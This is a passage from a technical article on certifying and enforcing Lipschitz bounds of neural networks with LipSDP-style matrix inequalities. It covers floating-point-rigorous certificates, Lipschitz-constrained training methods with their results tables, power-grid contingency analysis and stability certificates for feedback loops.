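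For deeper networks, the recursion for $S_k$ serves the same purpose. One inserts the returned multipliers, checks that every $S_k$ is positive definite, and then computes $\gamma$. If the check fails at some layer, shrinking that layer's multipliers fixes it, because the condition is $\Lambda_k^{-1}\succ\tfrac12\Gamma_k$.

These formulas are exact, but a computer evaluates them with rounding errors, so a rigorous certificate needs one more check. The check rounds $\rho(T)$ up slightly and tests whether $F=-M(\rho,T)$ is positive definite by Cholesky factorisation, which writes a matrix as $R^\top R$ with $R$ triangular. If the factorisation succeeds in ordinary double precision, standard error analysis guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue of $F$ is no lower than about $-10^{-16}\,N\,\mathrm{tr}(F)$. If it still succeeds after slightly more than this margin is subtracted from the diagonal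 of $F$, then $F$ is provably positive definite. For $N=1{,}000$ and a trace of 10,000, the margin is about $10^{-9}$.

The entries of $F$ must also be correct. This is easier to ensure when the inequality is written with an extra output block, because it then contains $W_1$ itself instead of $W_1^\top W_1$. The only products to compute are the entries of $TW_0$. If the weights are 32-bit numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, rounding the multipliers to 29 binary digits makes every product fit exactly into the 53 digits of double precision.

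Methods that don't use an SDP solver need similar care with norms and eigenvalues. The Lanczos algorithm approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so it can make a violation look smaller than it is. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore recomputed the eigenvalue with an exact method for the results they reported. Estimating a spectral norm by repeated multiplication also gives a value that is too low. In ECLipsE-Fast, an underestimate is safe when choosing the multipliers, because they remain valid up to twice the value in the formula, but the norm in the last step needs an upper bound. One option is $\|(W^\top W)^k\|_F^{1/(2k)}$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This bound is never below $\|W\|$ and approaches it as $k$ grows.

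Even a rigorous certificate applies to the network in exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds its calculations. If rounding moves each output by a distance of at most $e$, two computed outputs can differ by up to $L\|x-y\|+2e$, so a robustness guarantee for the deployed network has to include the extra $2e$.

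## Training and analysing systems with the same inequality

LipSDP takes a network's weights as given and searches for the multipliers that certify the smallest bound. One can also use the same inequality to train a network, by fixing the multipliers and searching for weights that satisfy a chosen bound. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, the 2020 preprint with the counterexample to coupled multipliers, takes this approach.

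### Fixing the multipliers

For one hidden layer and slopes in $[0,1]$, the matrix of Theorem 1 contains the product $W_1^\top W_1$, but the equivalent form with a separate output block does not. With $T$ fixed, that form is linear in $\rho$ and the weights, so the set of weights that satisfy it is convex. The same step works for deeper networks because only the last weight matrix appears squared in the tridiagonal form.

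The preprint sets the lower slope limit $\alpha$ to 0 throughout, because a positive $\alpha$ adds the term $-2\alpha\beta\,W_0^\top TW_0$ to the matrix, and the permitted weights then generally no longer form a convex set. Setting $\alpha=0$ loosens the bound for leaky ReLU but not for ReLU or tanh.

Fixing $T$ rules out many weights that would satisfy the bound. A single neuron with input weight $a$ and output weight $c$ has Lipschitz constant $|ac|$, so a bound of 1 permits all pairs with $|ac|\le1$. For a fixed multiplier $t$, the matrix inequality permits only the ellipse

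$$t^2a^2+c^2\le2t .$$

A ReLU neuron without a bias computes the same function with $a=c=1$ as with $a=2$, $c=\tfrac12$, but the ellipse for $t=1$ contains only the first of these pairs, and the ellipse for $t=\tfrac14$ only the second. All the ellipses together fill the region $|ac|\le1$, which is not convex. A training method with fixed multipliers can therefore search only one convex piece of the permitted region, determined by the choice of $T$.

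### Alternating between the loss and the inequality

The preprint first trains a network in the ordinary way, or with an L2 penalty on the squared weights, and runs LipSDP on it to obtain $T$. It then uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the weights. One copy, $W$, serves the training loss, and the other, $\bar W$, has to satisfy the matrix inequality. Each round has three steps:

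1. Gradient descent changes $W$ to lower the training loss plus a penalty for differing from $\bar W$.
2. An SDP changes $\bar W$ to bring it close to $W$ while satisfying the inequality.
3. A correction term accumulates the remaining difference $W-\bar W$ and pushes the copies together in the next round.

The training method has two versions. In the first, the SDP also minimises $\rho$, multiplied by a constant that sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Each SDP certifies a Lipschitz bound for $\bar W$, but the size of the bound is known only after the SDP is solved. In the second, the user chooses the bound and the SDP enforces it, so $\bar W$ satisfies it after every round. The copy $W$ may violate the bound until it agrees with $\bar W$, so the deployed network should use the weights $\bar W$.

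The experiments used the first version with tanh networks. In one task, networks with two hidden layers of 10 neurons sorted points in the plane into three classes. In the other, networks with one hidden layer of 50 neurons classified MNIST images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels.

| Task | Training | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Ordinary | 88.66% | 242 | 12.6 s |
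| Points | L2 penalty | 86.10% | 69.5 | 16.9 s |
| Points | ADMM | 90.56% | 67.2 | 531 s |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56.4 s |
| MNIST | L2 penalty | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57.4 s |
| MNIST | ADMM | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

On MNIST, ADMM lowered the Lipschitz bound by a factor of 11 and reduced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while an L2 penalty strong enough to give a similar bound reduced accuracy by about six points. ADMM training took 45 times as long as ordinary training. On test images with added random noise, the ADMM network's advantage was visible mainly at low noise levels.

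Updating $T$ during training would make the method less restrictive, but each round would then require solving another SDP. ADMM is also not guaranteed to converge, because the training loss is not convex.

### Layers that satisfy the inequality for any parameters

A different approach is to solve the matrix inequality by hand once and build the solution into the network. Training can then change the parameters freely, without an SDP. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, do this for the layer

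$$h(x)=x-2WG^{-1}\phi(W^\top x+b),$$

where $G$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and $W^\top W\preceq G$. If the activation function has slopes in $[0,1]$, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

To see why, let $\delta$ be the difference between two inputs, $v=W^\top\delta$ the resulting change in the neurons' inputs and $u$ the change in their outputs. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\|\delta-2WG^{-1}u\|^2&=\|\delta\|^2-4\,v^\top G^{-1}u+4\,u^\top G^{-1}W^\top WG^{-1}u\\&\le\|\delta\|^2-4\,u^\top G^{-1}(v-u)\ \le\ \|\delta\|^2 .\end{aligned}$$

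The first inequality uses $W^\top W\preceq G$, and the second uses LipSDP's constraint on the neurons, with the diagonal entries of $G^{-1}$ as multipliers. In the simplest case, with ReLU, $W=G=1$ and $b=0$, the layer computes $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$, whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

It remains to find a $G$ for every $W$. Gershgorin's theorem, which also underlies one of Syed and Hu's formulas, gives

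$$G_{ii}=\sum_j\bigl|(W^\top W)_{ij}\bigr|\,\frac{q_j}{q_i}$$

for any positive numbers $q_i$, which training can adjust along with the weights. Araujo and colleagues call the result an SDP-based Lipschitz layer. Choosing $G=\|W\|^2I$ instead gives the convex potential layer, an earlier design derived from differential equations. The condition $W^\top W\preceq G$ also makes the linear map $WG^{-1/2}$ 1-Lipschitz, which covers several older ways of normalising weight matrices.

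Araujo and colleagues report higher certified accuracy on image classification than earlier designs achieved. According to an October 2023 erratum, an implementation error made the numbers in the original conference paper inaccurate, so only the revised version is suitable for comparisons.

A network of such layers is 1-Lipschitz because each layer is. The matrix inequality therefore covers one layer at a time and can't take account of misalignment between layers. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, remove this limitation by parameterising the inequality for the whole network. They start from the fact that a matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it has the form $PP^\top$. They then choose the blocks of $P$ so that the product has the tridiagonal pattern of LipSDP, with diagonal matrices on its main diagonal. The result is a chain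 of sandwich layers,

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\phi\bigl(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}B\,h_{\text{in}}+b\bigr),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I ,$$

where $\Psi$ is diagonal with positive entries. A formula called the Cayley transform produces suitable $A$ and $B$ from unrestricted matrices, at the cost of a matrix inversion.

Each sandwich layer is 1-Lipschitz, but its matrices $A^\top\Psi$ and $\Psi^{-1}B$ may have norms above 1. When we write the chain as an ordinary network, $A^\top\Psi$ from one layer and $\Psi^{-1}B$ from the next combine into one weight matrix. Wang and Manchester prove that the resulting networks are exactly those for which LipSDP-Neuron certifies the chosen bound. For the single neuron above and a bound of 1, the parameterisation reaches every pair with $|ac|\le1$, including $a=c=1$ and $a=2$, $c=\tfrac12$, so it avoids the loss from fixing $T$. The search is still not convex,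 so gradient descent may miss the best network.

### Convex training of shallow networks

Yin and Lesage-Landry return to fixed multipliers but make the whole training problem convex. Their networks have one hidden ReLU layer and one output, and they minimise half the squared prediction error plus a constant times $\rho$. With $T$ fixed, the matrix inequality is already convex, but the prediction error is not, because the output weights multiply the input weights and ReLU has a corner.

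The method starts from a trained network, fixes its output weights, and records which neurons are active on each training example. Linear constraints keep this activation pattern unchanged. They therefore fix whether each ReLU passes on its input or returns zero for each training example, which makes the predictions on the training data linear in the input weights. The training problem becomes an SDP, and a solver can find its global optimum.

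The starting network satisfies all the constraints, so the solution cannot be worse. The method then updates $T$ by running LipSDP on the new weights, solves the convex problem again, and repeats. The objective never rises, but it may end above the global optimum of the original problem because the activation pattern and the output weights stay fixed.

Yin and Lesage-Landry tested the method on five regression tasks, with 100 hidden neurons and ten trials each. Starting from networks trained with the 2020 ADMM scheme, the method lowered the objective by an average of 3.7% to 7.5%, depending on the task. The starting pattern was essential. When they kept a random half of the neurons' patterns, the average objective was worse than ADMM's on every task and more than twice as high on two. The full method also improved predictions on deliberately disturbed inputs for some but not all combinations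 of task and starting network. The final $\sqrt\rho$ is a valid Lipschitz bound for the network at all inputs, even though the activation pattern is fixed only on the training data.

### The product bound as a training target

Kuang and colleagues question whether training needs the matrix inequality. The product bound is loose for ordinary networks, but many sets of weights compute nearly the same function. Penalising the product bound in the training objective can move the weights towards a set for which the bound is tight.

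They prove this for a simple case, a chain of square matrices whose product must be the identity. The smallest possible product of norms is 1, which is the chain's true Lipschitz constant, and the product reaches 1 exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally. For nonlinear networks, they offer the idea as a heuristic.

They also replace ReLU with an activation function that maps each number $t$ to the pair $(\cos t,\sin t)$. Its derivative has length 1 everywhere, so no neuron can saturate. Biases become unnecessary because $\sin(t+b)=\cos b\,\sin t+\sin b\,\cos t$. If two sine waves would cancel because of their biases, their weights now add up to zero, so the product bound reflects the cancellation. Training includes a penalty on the product bound, which grows stronger when the bound is above its target and weaker when it is below.

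Kuang and colleagues compared this method with ReLU networks built from sandwich layers, SDP-based Lipschitz layers and convex potential layers, among others. They trained MNIST classifiers at ten target Lipschitz bounds between 10 and 100. The table gives the training loss at three of these bounds.

| Method | Bound 10 | Bound 27.8 | Bound 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich layers | $4.4\times10^{-4}$ | $4.9\times10^{-6}$ | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ |
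| SDP-based Lipschitz layers | $4.0\times10^{-4}$ | $1.2\times10^{-5}$ | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ |
| Convex potential layers | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ | $2.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| Product bound, ReLU | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| Product bound, cosine and sine | $5.5\times10^{-4}$ | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | $8.4\times10^{-9}$ |

The new method had the lowest loss at the seven largest bounds, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the other three. At a bound of 100, even the ReLU network with a penalised product bound did better than sandwich layers. The practical difference was small, since every method correctly classified between 98.05% and 98.79% of the test images at every bound.

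The methods differed more in a second experiment, in which Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a learned norm. The cosine and sine networks had 12% to 24% lower training error than principal component analysis, the best affine method. SDP-based Lipschitz layers matched principal component analysis, and sandwich layers did worse, probably because they are difficult to train. The sandwich parameterisation includes ReLU networks whose biases keep all neurons active on the images, and such a network can reproduce an affine method with a certified bound of 1.

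### Power flows after a line failure

LipSDP can also analyse a larger system that contains a trained network. Power grid operators have to check how voltages would change if any single line failed. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (Rahman, Qin and Kekatos, 2026) does this with one network that predicts voltages from the power fed in or drawn at each node and was trained only on the intact grid.

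A failed line has the same effect as a change in power at its two ends, but that change depends on the unknown voltages. The method guesses the voltages, computes the change, runs the network to get new voltages and repeats. If each repetition brings any two guesses closer together and never leaves the permitted range of voltages, the process converges to a single answer. The first condition holds if

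$$4\,|y|\,L<1 ,$$

where $|y|$ measures how easily the line carries current and $L$ bounds the network's sensitivity to the power at the line's two ends. To compute $L$, Rahman and colleagues run LipSDP with only the columns of $W_0$ that belong to those inputs.

The experiment used a standard model grid with 118 nodes and a neural network with two hidden layers of 118 neurons. Of the 177 lines whose loss would not split the grid, all but three met the condition, although the abstract says that all of them did. The process also converged for those three, so the condition was too strict for them. Convergence does not show that the predictions are accurate, and the prediction errors were noticeably larger for the lines with the largest computed constants.

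However, the computed constants are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. To tighten them, Rahman and colleagues narrow the slope interval of each ReLU neuron according to the range $[l,u]$ of its input. If the range includes both negative and positive values, they use $u/(u-l)$ as the upper slope limit. For the range $[-1,1]$ this limit is $\tfrac12$, but ReLU has slope 1 between any two positive inputs. With this limit, LipSDP would give a single neuron with both weights equal to 1 a bound of $\tfrac12$, half the true constant. Hashemi and colleagues, whom the paper cites for the technique, correctly keep the limit at 1 for neurons whose input may change sign.

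The 174 passes are therefore not proofs of convergence. Repeating the calculation with the correct limit would show how many lines still pass. The observed convergence doesn't depend on the error, but it covers only the scenarios the researchers simulated.

### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a network takes a machine's state as input, and its output influences the next state. Hashemi and colleagues used the quadratic constraints to certify stability around a known resting state. The network's biases can shift or remove that state, so Wang and colleagues instead compared two arbitrary runs of the same system.

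Let $x_k$ and $x_k'$ be the machine's states at step $k$ in the two runs, $d_k$ and $d_k'$ the disturbances acting on it, and $e_k$ and $e_k'$ the outputs of interest. For a loop without other uncertain components, the SDP looks for a positive definite matrix $P$ such that $V_k=(x_k-x_k')^\top P\,(x_k-x_k')$ satisfies

$$V_{k+1}-V_k+\|e_k-e_k'\|^2-\gamma\,\|d_k-d_k'\|^2\le0$$

at every step. It proves this from the neurons' constraints by the S-procedure, as LipSDP does for a single network. Adding up the steps shows that the total squared difference between the outputs is at most $\gamma$ times that between the disturbances, plus a term for the different starting states. The number $\sqrt\gamma$ thus bounds a Lipschitz constant of the whole loop.

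A simpler test, the small-gain method, uses only the network's Lipschitz bound and can fail on very stable systems. One example is $x_{k+1}=\tfrac12x_k-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_k)$. The network has Lipschitz constant 1, so based on that bound alone, the distance between two runs could grow by a factor of 1.5 per step. But the slope of $-\mathrm{ReLU}$ is either 0 or $-1$, so all chord slopes of the full map lie between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and any two runs approach each other. The full SDP can use this information because it keeps the constraint on the neuron.

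As a compromise for larger networks, Wang and colleagues propose using a scalable Lipschitz estimator for all layers except the last, then combining the result with the last layer and the machine in a smaller SDP. The loop may be stable even if this method finds no certificate.

The tests covered two artificial systems, using networks with 50 neurons per layer, and a model of one spacecraft docking with another. In the docking model, a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a linear controller, and thruster strength may be off by up to 5%. The table lists the smallest certified $\sqrt\gamma$ for each method, with the best estimator in each case.

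| System | Full SDP | Small gain | Reduced method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional, 20 layers | 6.48 | 7.40 | 6.51 |
| One-dimensional, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.61 | 6.92 |
| Five-dimensional, 20 layers | 7.76 | 9.82 | 7.91 |
| Five-dimensional, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 10.29 | 7.72 |
| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.79 | 1.23 |

For the spacecraft, the small-gain bound is 56% higher than the full SDP's bound, and the reduced method's bound is 7% higher than the full SDP's. The full SDP's error is unknown because Wang and colleagues give no lower bound on the true gain.

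The certificate also guarantees that, without disturbances, any two runs approach each other, but not that they settle at a fixed state. Wang and colleagues construct a loop with a time-varying component that satisfies the inequality and never settles. If one run does settle, all others converge to the same state.
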